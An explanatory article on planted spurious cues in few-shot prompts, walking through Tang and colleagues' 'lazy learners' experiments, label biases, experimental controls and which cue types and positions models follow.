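# Planted Spurious Cues in Few-Shot Prompts and When Language Models Follow Them

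## How a few examples in a prompt can support the wrong rule

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In few-shot prompting, people give the model a new task by writing a few solved examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, followed by an unsolved case for the model to complete. Picking up a task from the prompt alone is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training sets.

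The examples in a prompt can fit more than one rule. Suppose the same irrelevant word appears in every favourable film review in the prompt and in none of the unfavourable ones. The labels can then be predicted equally well from the reviews' meaning or from that word. Researchers build such prompts on purpose to find out whether a model's answers follow the meaning or the word.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3 and classified prompts by how many demonstrations they contained. Few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompts contained one, and zero-shot prompts contained only a plain-language instruction. Later classification experiments often use only four demonstrations. Few-shot prompting is still standard advice to developers. Google Cloud's *Include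 few-shot examples* recommends it, but says clear instructions should always accompany the examples. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends making examples varied enough that its model Claude "doesn't pick up unintended patterns".

### From prompt to prediction

Write P for a prompt containing k input-label pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and x for the new input. The model supplies a conditional probability, p(y | P, x): how likely the label y is as the continuation, given the prompt and the new input. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, use this notation and expand it for labels longer than one token. If y consists of the tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the model multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

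p(y | P, x) = p(w₁ | P, x) × p(w₂ | P, x, w₁) × p(w₃ | P, x, w₁, w₂) × …

In sentiment classification, the labels are ordinary words such as "Positive" and "Negative". Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, describe the usual procedure, which is to predict whichever label word the model gives the higher probability. The model receives the demonstrations only as text before the new input, and nothing in that text indicates which feature of x₁ is the reason for its label y₁.

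### Four reviews and the word "water"

Take a prompt with four short film reviews and their labels, followed by a fifth review for the model to classify.

| | Review | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two hours I will never get back. | Negative |
| 2 | A tender story, beautifully acted. water | Positive |
| 3 | The funniest script in years. water | Positive |
| 4 | The plot collapses after ten minutes. | Negative |
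| New | Stale jokes and a wooden lead. water | ? |

The word "water" is the planted cue, and Positive, the label it appears with, is the target label. Tang and colleagues used this word in their experiments, where they chose cues that had little to do with the meaning of the text.

Two rules fit all four demonstrations. The intended rule labels a review by its meaning. The cue rule labels it Positive if it contains "water" and Negative otherwise. The fifth review is Negative under the intended rule but Positive under the cue rule. The rules would also give different labels to a positive review without "water". They give the same label to any review built like the demonstrations, so a model that followed the cue and ignored the meaning would score 100% on a test of such reviews, and nobody would notice that it was using the wrong rule.

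Other rules also fit the demonstrations, such as "no full stop means Positive", since both negative reviews end in a full stop and neither positive one does. That rule also gives Positive for the fifth review. An experimenter who sees that answer has some evidence that the model did not go by meaning, but can't yet tell whether it went by the word or by the missing punctuation. Another prompt, with a full stop after each "water", would help to settle this.

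### Why more of the same examples do not help

Adding demonstrations helps only if the new ones distinguish between the possible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with no planted cue. A prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both "name the capital" and "name the largest city" fit these pairs, but the first rule gives Washington and the second gives New York. Adding pairs that match Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out the capital rule, since neither city is a capital.

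They work within a line of theory that treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task, with the demonstrations as evidence. For two candidate rules, Bayes' theorem gives

p(cue rule | P) / p(intended rule | P) = [p(cue rule) / p(intended rule)] × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₖ

where Rᵢ is the probability of the i-th demonstration under the cue rule divided by its probability under the intended rule. In the "water" prompt both rules yield the correct label every time. If the reviews themselves are equally likely under either rule, each R equals 1, and the odds after four demonstrations, or four hundred, are the odds the model started with. Tong and colleagues derive a prediction error that shrinks like e^(−αN) as the number of demonstrations N grows, plus a term for the model's departure from the ideal reasoner. The rate α depends on how well the demonstrations separate the intended task from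 its nearest rival. Where the two never disagree there is no separation, and their guarantee does not apply.

The condition that the reviews are equally likely under both rules matters because film reviews do not normally end in "water". That ending is less surprising if the word decides the label, so an odd cue could push each R above 1 and shift the odds towards the cue rule. Following the cue would then be a defensible reading of a strange prompt. But the starting odds should heavily favour meaning, since "Sentiment", "Positive" and "Negative" all suggest a familiar task. Real models may not reason this way, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

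Tong and colleagues also tested this general point on a small scale by asking two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Some prompts used distinctive national sports as demonstrations, and others used sports that several relations could explain. With eight demonstrations, the smaller model (30 billion parameters) scored 56% with the distinctive set and 16% with the ambiguous one, while the larger model (235 billion) scored 60% and 20%. Using the distinctive set instead of the ambiguous one raised each model's score by about 40 points, whereas the larger model scored only about four points higher than the smaller one on either set, despite having nearly eight times the parameters. The two sets also differ in content, so ambiguity may not account for the whole gap between them.

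A wrong answer to an ambiguous prompt is hard to interpret. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) point out in *Beyond Prediction* that when several rules fit the same demonstrations, a model may miss the intended one because of the evidence and not because of a flaw in the model. To remove this ambiguity, they gave four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters sets of 100 or 200 demonstrations that only one rule could explain, then asked them to label new cases and state the rule. The models often labelled well but stated the rule badly, typically by including attributes that had no effect on the label. Correct labels are thus weak evidence that a model has found the correct rule, even when only one rule fits the demonstrations.

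### Shortcut learning

The problem predates prompting. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or changed conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions varied, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the pictures could not show which one was intended.

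The best-known cases in language come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses for the main datasets, and their writing habits became cues to the labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of one dataset (SNLI) correctly, where always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. Words such as "nobody" and "never" were signs of contradiction. Some of these accidental cues predict the label as perfectly as a planted one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in its inference data was labelled a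 contradiction.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed how to catch a model using a cue of this kind. They suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. In the training data they used, 2,158 examples supported that rule and 261 contradicted it. To test for it, they wrote pairs on which the rule fails, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" with the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Four models that had scored well on the ordinary test got most types of these pairs right less than 10% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so a model can score this low only by consistently applying some wrong rule.

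All of these shortcuts came from training, and few-shot prompting at first seemed likely to avoid some of them. Brown and colleagues listed the exploitation of spurious features among the dangers of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), and a lower risk of learning an overly narrow distribution among the advantages of few-shot prompting. Tang and colleagues tested this by planting cues in prompts. They reported that models followed the cues without any weight updates, and called such models "lazy learners".

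The name "lazy" has stuck to the in-context version of shortcut learning. It suggests that the model had the better rule available and took the easier one, but the experiments show only a pattern of answers. Tang and colleagues themselves describe the prompt as containing two mappings to the target label, one from the meaning of the text and one from the cue, and either is a legitimate inference from the demonstrations.

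### Biases that need no planted cue

A model can also give the wrong label for reasons that have nothing to do with "water". Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels that came near its end, and labels that are common words in general. When three positive film reviews were followed by one negative, a 2.7-billion-parameter version answered Negative nearly 90% of the time, so the last label outweighed the majority. For one set of four demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 54% to 93% depending on their order. On a topic dataset with the same number of items in each class, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". When Zhao and colleagues gave the model one negative and one positive demonstration, then replaced the new review with the string "N/A", it still gave Positive a probability of 62%. These figures are for GPT-3 and may not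 hold for current models, but similar biases can distort a test of any model.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), distinguishes acquired shortcuts from instinctive ones. Acquired shortcuts are those a model takes from patterns in the demonstrations, and a planted cue is a pure case. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences the model already has, such as for common label words or for the last answer seen. The survey classifies the preference for the most frequent label as acquired because it depends on the demonstrations, but the preference for the last label, which it classifies as instinctive, depends on them too. For experiments, a more practical test is whether the effect would remain if the cue were removed, as both of these label preferences would.

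Song and colleagues warn that the two kinds of shortcut interact, and that studying acquired shortcuts alone may lead to biased conclusions. For example, the "water" prompt has two labels of each kind, so label frequency favours neither answer. It ends on a negative review, so a bias towards the last label would favour Negative. If it ended on a positive review, that bias alone could make the model answer Positive, even with no cue in the prompt. If the model answers Positive to the prompt as written, neither bias explains it, but a general preference for the word "Positive" might. Running the same reviews in the same order with "water" deleted throughout would test for that preference.

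## Planting a cue and testing whether the model uses it

One wrong answer to the "water" prompt proves little, because a model can mislabel a review for many reasons. To show that the word is responsible, an experimenter needs to test many reviews, some with the cue and some without. Tang and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2023 and described it as the first study of shortcut learning in a setting without training.

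### The procedure

The method has four steps.

1. Choose a cue s and a target label c. The cue should have no bearing on the task.
2. Insert s into every demonstration whose label is c, and leave the other demonstrations alone.
3. Collect test inputs whose true label is not c, and insert s into each of them.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on these inputs, and subtract it from its accuracy on clean inputs with a clean prompt. The difference is the accuracy drop, in percentage points.

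If s is "water" and c is Positive, the test inputs are negative reviews that end in "water". Researchers call such a set an anti-shortcut test. The intended rule and the cue rule give different answers on every item, and only the intended rule's answer is correct.

Tang and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and four of Meta's OPT, the largest with 13 billion parameters. All six are small and old by current standards, so their results illustrate the method better than they describe today's models. Three of the four datasets contain reviews labelled positive or negative, with film reviews in SST2 and MR and product reviews in CR. The fourth, OLID, contains social media posts labelled offensive or not. Each prompt in the main experiments had four demonstrations, and the cue came at the end of every text that contained it. One cue was a single word and the other was the sentence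 "This is a shortcut." In other experiments, they varied the type and position of the cue.

Few-shot accuracy depends heavily on which demonstrations a prompt contains. To reduce this noise, the researchers ranked their prompts by accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples separate from the test set) and averaged the results of the ten best. The published figures therefore show accuracy with good prompts rather than typical ones, and they include no measure of how much the results varied among the ten.

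### From 63% to 22%

GPT2-large labelled 63.46% of the MR reviews correctly with clean prompts. Its accuracy fell to 22.01% when the word cue was in both the prompt and the test reviews, and to 10.73% with the sentence cue.

GPT2-large chose the wrong label 78% of the time, and the fall below 50% accuracy matters more than the size of the drop. A stray word at the end of a review might confuse a model and push its accuracy towards 50%, the score for guessing, but confusion alone wouldn't push it lower. Something must have consistently pointed the model to the wrong label, as with the inference models that McCoy and colleagues tested, and the cue rule would do that.

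A rough calculation shows how often the model may have followed the cue. Suppose it does so on a share q of the reviews and labels the rest with accuracy a. Its score on the anti-shortcut test is then

score = (1 − q) × a

Under this simple model, a score of 22.01% means that GPT2-large followed the cue on about 65% of the reviews (q), if its accuracy on the rest (a) was the clean 63.46%. That share would be 56% if the remaining answers were coin flips and 78% if they were all correct.

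Scores near or above 50% are much harder to interpret. On the product reviews, the word cue lowered GPT2-large's score from 60.04% to 51.48%. The model may have followed the cue on one review in seven, or guessed on nearly all of them. On SST2, the word cue lowered the largest OPT model's score from 96.03% to 75.40%, which would fit following the cue on 21% of the reviews or guessing on 45%. Adding the cue to positive reviews as well could separate these explanations. The cue and the meaning agree in those reviews, so a model that follows the cue should do as well as before or better, while a model that is guessing should do worse.

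A small number of test reviews can be enough. Guessing would get four or fewer out of 20 right only about six times in a thousand. But that figure assumes the 20 answers are independent, and answers that share a set of demonstrations are not, because an unlucky set can affect them all. So 20 reviews under each of several prompts are better evidence than 100 under one.

### When a low score is only label bias

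A model can also score far below 50% because it favors the target label regardless of the text. On a two-label task, every item in the anti-shortcut test has the same true label. If the target is Positive, every true label is Negative, so a model that always answers Positive scores 0% without using the cue.

Tang and colleagues left GPT-2 out of their OLID results because both versions labelled every post offensive. Such a model would score 0% on the anti-shortcut test if the target label were "offensive" and 100% if it were "not offensive", so neither score would measure the cue's effect.

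Demonstrations can produce the same effect without a planted cue. Ming Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations, all labeled "cat", then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. None scored above 12%, although they scored 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels. The largest model labeled 42% of the dogs correctly when seven of the eight demonstrations were labeled "cat", and none when all eight were.

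Two of Liu's precautions also apply to cue experiments. With all-cat prompts, Liu reported accuracy on the dog items alone, because the cat items were trivially correct and averaging them in would have hidden the failure. Liu also ran the reverse experiment, with all-dog prompts and cat items, and found the same collapse. In a cue experiment, reversing the target label helps separate the cue's effect from a fixed preference for one label. If a model follows the cue, accuracy should drop whichever label is the target. A preference for "Positive" would make the drop larger when "Positive" is the target and smaller when it isn't.

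Tang and colleagues do not state which label was their target or make clear whether they kept the target-label reviews, without the cue, in the test set. If they did, a model that always answered Positive would have scored about 50%, not 0%, so 22% would be stronger evidence that GPT2-large used the cue.

### Four conditions instead of two

The accuracy drop is the difference in accuracy between a condition with the cue in both the prompt and the test inputs and a condition with the cue in neither. To find out which of the two changes is responsible, an experimenter also needs the two conditions with the cue in only one place. The four conditions form a two-by-two design, shown here with the results Tang and colleagues report for GPT2-large on MR with the word cue.

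| | Test inputs without the cue | Test inputs with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt without the cue** | 63.46% | within 4 points of 63.46% |
| **Prompt with the cue** | 65.99% | 22.01% |

The condition with no cue anywhere shows whether the model can do the task. GPT2-base, the smallest model, scored between 50% and 53% on the three review datasets, about the same as guessing. Because it showed little ability to judge reviews by meaning even without a cue, the drop of only 0.21 points in its SST2 accuracy with the word cue is not evidence that it relied on meaning.

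If inserting the cue had spoiled the demonstrations, accuracy would also fall when the cue appeared only in the prompt. Tang and colleagues write that the change in this condition was "less than 5%" on all datasets. In their table of 36 comparisons, which leaves out OLID, the one exception is GPT2-large, which gained 6.44 points on SST2 with the sentence cue. This hardly threatens the main result, because accuracy rose and the corresponding accuracy drop was 48.08 points. Such shifts matter more where the drop is small. For the OPT model with 2.7 billion parameters, the word cue lowered accuracy on SST2 by 0.82 points, but merely adding it to the prompt changed accuracy by 0.87 points, so the drop is no evidence of cue-following.

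When the cue appears only in the test inputs, the model has had no chance to connect it with a label. If accuracy still falls, the cue must be garbling the review or pushing the model towards a label by its own meaning. Tang and colleagues report a difference of less than 4% on all datasets but give no table, so readers can't check the results for individual models, including whether accuracy rose or fell.

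*Cue in both.* This is the anti-shortcut test, and the other three conditions are needed to interpret it.

The effect of the planted link is the harm that the cue does in the test inputs when the prompt has linked it to a label, minus the harm it does when the prompt has not. Write A for accuracy, with a first subscript of 1 if the cue is in the prompt and a second of 1 if it is in the test inputs:

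effect = (A₁₀ − A₁₁) − (A₀₀ − A₀₁)

For GPT2-large on MR, the first bracket is 65.99 − 22.01, or 43.98 points. The second is between −4 and 4, so the effect is between about 40 and 48 points. The plain accuracy drop of 41.45 falls inside that range because neither control changed accuracy much, but an experimenter can't know that without running the controls.

The formula works only if all four figures come from the same inputs, and here they may not. Tang and colleagues tested the cue-bearing prompts on the original test data, which includes both classes. A prompt that pushed the model towards Positive in general would lose accuracy on negative reviews and gain it on positive ones, so the average might not change. Suppose that half of the reviews were negative and that the 22.01% is for negative reviews alone. With an overall accuracy of 65.99%, the model must have got at least 32% of the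 negative reviews right, even if it got every positive one right. At that minimum, adding the cue to the test reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews by only 10 points. The true drop is probably much larger, but separate figures for each class would have settled it. Counting the answers that change would also help. Song and colleagues list a metric for this, the fluctuation rate, which is the share of predictions that differ after a change to the input. It would show changes in both directions, which can cancel out in an average.

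Measurements of other kinds of cue need the same subtraction. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies a sentence that attributes an opinion to an authority, placed before a multiple-choice question. It defines the cue's effect as the rate at which models choose the named option with the cue, minus the rate without it. It calls the rate without the cue "not optional" because models already tend to choose early options, and the raw rate would count that tendency as an effect of the cue.

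*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) gives a complete example of a two-by-two analysis, though on a different question. It tested whether asking a model to explain its answer helps it disregard an irrelevant passage. The experiment used 60 graduate economics problems and 38 models. Each problem came with or without an irrelevant passage, and with or without a request to explain the answer.

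| | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 points |
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% | 13.1 points |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy with and without the passage, but it did not shrink the loss. The losses with and without an explanation differ by 1.5 points. In Akimitsu's regression, which adjusts for the particular models and problems, the difference is 1.4 points with a standard error of 1.3, so it may well be zero. The standard error takes into account that answers from the same model, or to the same problem, tend to be right or wrong together. Treating the study's more than 45,000 scored answers as independent would have made the estimates look far more certain than they are. Standard errors in a cue experiment likewise need to account for answers that share a prompt or a test input.

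### Irrelevant text that changes answers by itself

Akimitsu's passage lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 points on average, although the problems came with no demonstrations linking it to an answer. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with it. The passage was typically 37 words long and looked relevant to the problem, so a single stray word should lower accuracy less. But the result shows that a fall in accuracy after inserting a cue is not enough to establish that a model learned anything from its prompt.

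In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for irrelevant text that would change answers in a chosen direction. A language model wrote system prompts (instructions that come before the user's question) about things like lighthouses and sealed ledgers. A filter removed any prompt containing a word from a list of forbidden task terms. The researchers then scored the remaining prompts on sample questions, had the language model write variations on the best ones, and repeated this for three rounds. They tested the best prompts on questions not used in the search, using four models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the models had no planted correlation to pick up.

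On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the biggest model chose option A 99.7% of the time under the most effective prompt of this kind, compared with 92.2% when told outright to always pick the first answer. Other prompts raised the same model's average accuracy across seven benchmarks to 73.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompting methods.

These prompts are less irrelevant than they look. The language model that wrote the option A prompts had instructions to steer towards the first option without naming it, and one of its prompts hints at that option through a metaphor, describing a cave in which only the first breath leaves a visible cloud. To test whether meaning was necessary, Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts made mostly of gibberish, with a few plain words about the form of the answer. With gibberish prompts, the largest model reached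 55.2% accuracy on GPQA, about the same as with readable prompts (54.4%), but it chose option A only 56.7% of the time. So the option A effect depended largely on meaning, unlike the gain in accuracy.

The guessing rate also matters when judging attempts to steer models towards wrong answers. Under the most effective such prompt, the largest model got 72% of the GPQA questions wrong. Guessing among four options would get 75% wrong on average. The prompt harmed the model's performance, but the 72% error rate is not evidence that the model was picking out wrong answers.

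Batorski and colleagues chose the most effective prompts out of many candidates, so their results show how far irrelevant text can move a model, not how far an arbitrary planted word will. The effects were also specific to a model and a task. One model scored 14% on school arithmetic with a prompt found for it on medical questions, and 90% with a prompt found for arithmetic, possibly because a prompt written for multiple-choice questions calls for a letter, while the arithmetic problems need a number. Each combination of model, dataset and cue therefore needs its own control, rather than one borrowed from another study or run on a different model.

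### Whether the cue was "water" or "movie"

Tang and colleagues are inconsistent about their word cue. It is "water" in their description of the set-up and their analysis of which words influenced the model, but "movie" in their main results and an example prompt.

The word "movie" is common in film reviews, so it would appear naturally in some of the negative demonstrations, where it would weaken the cue's match with the target label, and in some of the test reviews meant to be free of the cue. Both problems would tend to make the measured effect smaller. "Water" is rare in film reviews and has neither problem.

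A word from the subject area may also favour a label by itself. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, fed random words to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and recorded the probability it gave each label. Random English words favoured neither "neutral" nor "hate". With random words from a hate-speech detection dataset of tweets, the model gave "hate" a probability of 95%, even though the dataset had nearly equal numbers of each label. They found no such bias with words from SST2, a dataset of film reviews, but that test averaged over many words, so a single word such as "movie" could still favour one label.

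There is some evidence that the choice between "film" and "movie" carries information. Follows analysed over five million online reviews in *film verses movie* and found that people write "movie" more often about action, adventure and science fiction, and "film" more often about war stories and dramas. The genres that reviewers tend to call films also have higher average scores from critics. The word choice is linked to genre and prestige, not directly to whether a given review is favourable, so any effect on a sentiment label is probably small.

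Text that seems to have no content may still bias a model towards one label. One way to correct a model's label bias is to adjust its answers for the probabilities it gives the labels when the input is just "N/A". When Fei and colleagues did this with GPT-J on sentiment tasks, the corrected answers were biased towards the positive label, which suggests that "N/A" is not neutral. The sentence cue "This is a shortcut." raises a different worry, because a capable model might take it as a comment on the prompt. Putting the cue only in the test inputs would reveal a bias towards one label, but only if the experimenter reports the result for each cue and each label. It would not show whether a model reads the sentence as advice about the demonstrations, because the model could do that only if the cue also appeared in the demonstrations. Repeating the experiment with several unrelated cues is a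 better check for that.

### Reading the answer correctly

Even with all the controls in place, the result depends on how the experimenter turns a model's output into a label. A model that writes freely may not answer the intended question. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Llama model often responded to few-shot prompts by answering every demonstration in turn, so a program that read the first line recorded the answer to the first demonstration. The researchers then generated longer outputs and scored the answer to the test question. This lowered the original Gemma model's average score on held-out cues from 0.596 to 0.546.

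A different scoring rule could change much more than that. For one cue that used squares, the original Llama model scored 0.065 if the researchers counted a list of answers as no answer, and 0.539 if they dropped only the lists that never reached the test question. Both rules are reasonable, but the cue appears to have almost no effect under the first and a large effect under the second. Comparing the probabilities of the label words avoids this problem, but it requires access to those probabilities and can miss what the model would have written.

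### What to state when reporting the experiment

A sound report of a planted-cue experiment states:

- the exact model version, and how the experimenter scored answers, including lists, refusals and answers outside the label set;
- the cue word for word, its position, and how often it occurs naturally in the dataset;
- the target label, with results for each label in that role;
- the number of demonstrations, their labels and order, and how the experimenter chose them;
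- the number of test inputs, and whether they all come from the non-target class;
- accuracy in all four conditions on the same inputs, separately for each class, next to the score that guessing would give;
- the effect calculated from all four conditions, with a margin of error that allows for shared prompts and repeated test inputs.

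## Which cues models pick up most readily

Of the two main cues that Tang and colleagues planted, the sentence "This is a shortcut." was much stronger than the single word. It lowered accuracy more in 21 of 22 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the four OPT models and four datasets, accuracy fell by 31 points with the sentence and 11 with the word. Even GPT2-base, which could hardly judge reviews, fell from 52% to 10% accuracy on product reviews when the sentence was added. A model can apparently follow a cue in a task it can't do, though a general push towards the target label could produce the same score.

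The sentence cue may be stronger because it is longer, though its meaning may matter too. In tests that repeated a word cue 1, 2, 4 or 8 times, more repetitions produced larger drops. Testing four unrelated words in the same place as the sentence would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

### Letters, symbols and words

Tang and colleagues also compared short cues on the SST2 film reviews. They tried letter strings such as "cf" and "pbx", symbols such as "*" and "$", common words such as "people", and rare ones such as "solipsism". The effects were mostly similar, but symbols hurt GPT2-base's performance much more than the other cues did, and rare words hurt the OPT models' performance slightly more. The paper plots the results without exact values or margins of error, so the slight difference for rare words may be due to chance.

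The effect also changed little across four prompt templates, which introduced the text as "Review" or "Input" and used either "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. Choosing better demonstrations didn't help. The researchers sorted prompts into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on clean validation reviews, and the cue still did harm with the good ones. This is not surprising, because clean reviews contain no cue, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how a prompt makes the model treat one.

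### The place next to the label

The cue's position mattered more. Tang and colleagues put the sentence cue at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The drop was largest with the cue at the end and smallest with it at random points. They conclude that models respond more to cues in a fixed place, and they link the larger drop at the end to the bias towards late material that Zhao and colleagues reported.

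A simpler possibility is that the model gets the target label by continuing a string it has already seen, without treating "water" as a property of the review. In the "water" prompt, the cue always comes immediately before the word "Sentiment" and the label. A cue placed at a random point has different neighbours each time, so no such string recurs. Putting a fixed neutral phrase between the cue and the label would help to tell these explanations apart.

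Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, seem to find the opposite, but the two findings don't conflict because their experiment measured how much irrelevant text distracts a model rather than how readily it learns a cue. They added phrases such as "and red is red", repeated five times, to the start or end of a premise or hypothesis in an inference task. Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-4, were least accurate when the phrases came at the start of the premise or hypothesis. The phrases appeared only in the test inputs, and nothing in the prompt linked them to a label.

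### One demonstration in eight

In the oddest result, Tang and colleagues found that planting the cue in one of eight demonstrations did more harm than planting it in four. If the labels were balanced, planting it in four put it in every demonstration with the target label, so the cue and the label matched perfectly, while planting it in one left three demonstrations with the target label and no cue.

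One demonstration with the cue might be enough for a model to follow it. The three demonstrations that have the target label without the cue contradict the full cue rule, which gives the other label to any text without the cue, but they are consistent with a narrower rule that any text with the cue gets the target label. The narrower rule gets every altered input in the anti-shortcut test wrong, because all of them contain the cue. The new review also shares a conspicuous feature with exactly one demonstration, and a model may copy the label of the closest match.

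None of this explains why one cue-bearing demonstration should be worse than four, since all four would have the same label to copy. The order of the demonstrations might explain it, because models are biased towards labels that appear late in the prompt. If the single cue-bearing demonstration was often last, both the cue and its position would have favoured its label, but Tang and colleagues do not say where it was. The difference could also be noise, since they plot the result without a margin of error.

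It is reasonable to accept that one occurrence of a cue can do harm, but not yet that fewer occurrences do more harm. A repeat of the experiment should use the same reviews, put the single demonstration containing the cue in each of the eight positions in turn, and test each label as the target.

### Marking a name with "##"

A cue can also mark where an answer is. Tang and colleagues tested this with information extraction, in which the model has to copy the answer out of the text. One dataset had sentences about films, and the answer was the director's name. The researchers put "##" on both sides of that name in the demonstrations but around an actor's name in the test inputs, so a model that copied the marked text would give the actor. A second dataset asked for the departure date in a flight query, and there they marked a randomly chosen word in the test input.

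The drops were smaller than in classification. For the OPT models, they averaged 7 points across both datasets and both cues. The results table labels these cues "letter" and "word", so it isn't clear which figures belong to "##". Tang and colleagues suggest that the cue was weaker because its position varied from text to text, which fits their finding about random positions.

Other differences between the tasks could matter as much. Words such as "directed by" point strongly to the right name. A randomly marked word in a flight query will rarely look like a date, whereas a marked actor is at least a person connected with the film. A lower score is also less informative here than on a two-label task, because there are many wrong answers and the model may not have given the marked one. The share of answers that exactly match the marked words would show directly how often it did.

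### Where later studies put the cue

Later studies tested a wider range of cues, but not all planted them in demonstrations. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted theirs in training data and fine-tuned models on it. Yuan and colleagues altered only the test inputs. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite both in their survey under acquired shortcuts, which come from demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) did vary the demonstrations in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, as did Schoch and Ji (2025) in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*.

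| Study | Cues | Where the cue was | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Words, symbols, a sentence, style | Demonstrations and test inputs | GPT-2, OPT |
| Schoch and Ji | Length of the text | Demonstrations and test inputs | Llama 3 8B and four others |
| Zhou, Xu and colleagues | Topics such as food or price | Demonstrations or training data, and test inputs | GPT-3.5, DistilBERT, Llama 2 7B |
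| Zhou, Tang and colleagues | Words, style, topics | Training data and test inputs | BERT, Llama 2, Llama 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Word overlap, negation, added text, style | Test inputs only | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and five others |

### Writing style

Tang and colleagues also used style as a cue, with texts in the manner of the Bible or Shakespeare, and reported a noticeable drop in accuracy. They consider style a more realistic cue than a stray word. Style is also harder to test, because rewriting a text changes all of it and may make the meaning that the intended rule depends on less clear.

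Yuan and colleagues found that restyling test inputs can greatly lower accuracy even when the prompt links the style to no label. They used a style-transfer model to turn the premises of an inference dataset into Biblical English, and gave the tested models three ordinary demonstrations. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 72.0%, and Gemini-Pro's from 77.9% to 60.5%. The task differs from sentiment classification, so these losses can't simply be subtracted from those of Tang and colleagues. A style experiment will probably overstate how much the model learned from its prompt unless it includes a condition in which only the test inputs are restyled.

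Zhou, Tang and colleagues compared style with other cues in training data. In one task, models labeled short texts as neutral, amused, joyful or excited. The researchers inserted the word "honestly" into none of the neutral training texts, a third of the amused ones, two thirds of the joyful ones and all of the excited ones. In other versions of the data, the cue was one of 15 expressions with a similar meaning, a sentence naming a country instead of a city, a formal instead of a casual style, or Shakespeare's style instead of Hemingway's. They tested the fine-tuned models on texts with the same pattern and on texts with the pattern reversed.

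The table shows the difference between the two tests in macro F1, a score out of 100 that weights each class equally.

| Cue | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "honestly" | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| One of 15 similar expressions | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Country or city | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal or casual | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 31 | 34 | 37 |

The two style cues did the most harm in nearly every case, and a fixed word did more harm than a set of similar expressions. The difference between countries and cities had almost no effect on the Llama models, but BERT, a much smaller and older model, lost 43 points because of it. Weakening the correlation in the training data generally reduced the harm, unlike in the one-in-eight experiment.

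Style may be relevant to emotion, however. In the study's example of Shakespearean style, a plain remark about a beer is rewritten to begin with "Hark!" and praise the beer's "wondrous balance". In the reversed test, all the neutral texts were in Shakespeare's style, and a model might reasonably label some of them excited. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting may have changed some true labels, though they think this doesn't affect their conclusions. The ranking of the cues also changed with the dataset. On Yelp reviews with five star ratings, Llama 2 7B lost only 3 to 6 points to any cue, while Llama 2 13B lost 56 to "honestly".

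### Topic and length

A prompt can link a label with a topic without repeating any word. Zhou, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight demonstrations. In a typical biased prompt, the four that mentioned food were all positive and the four that didn't were all negative. A balanced prompt had both labels in each group. To measure the effect, they calculated

bias = (accuracy on positive texts with the topic − accuracy on positive texts without it) − (the same difference for negative texts)

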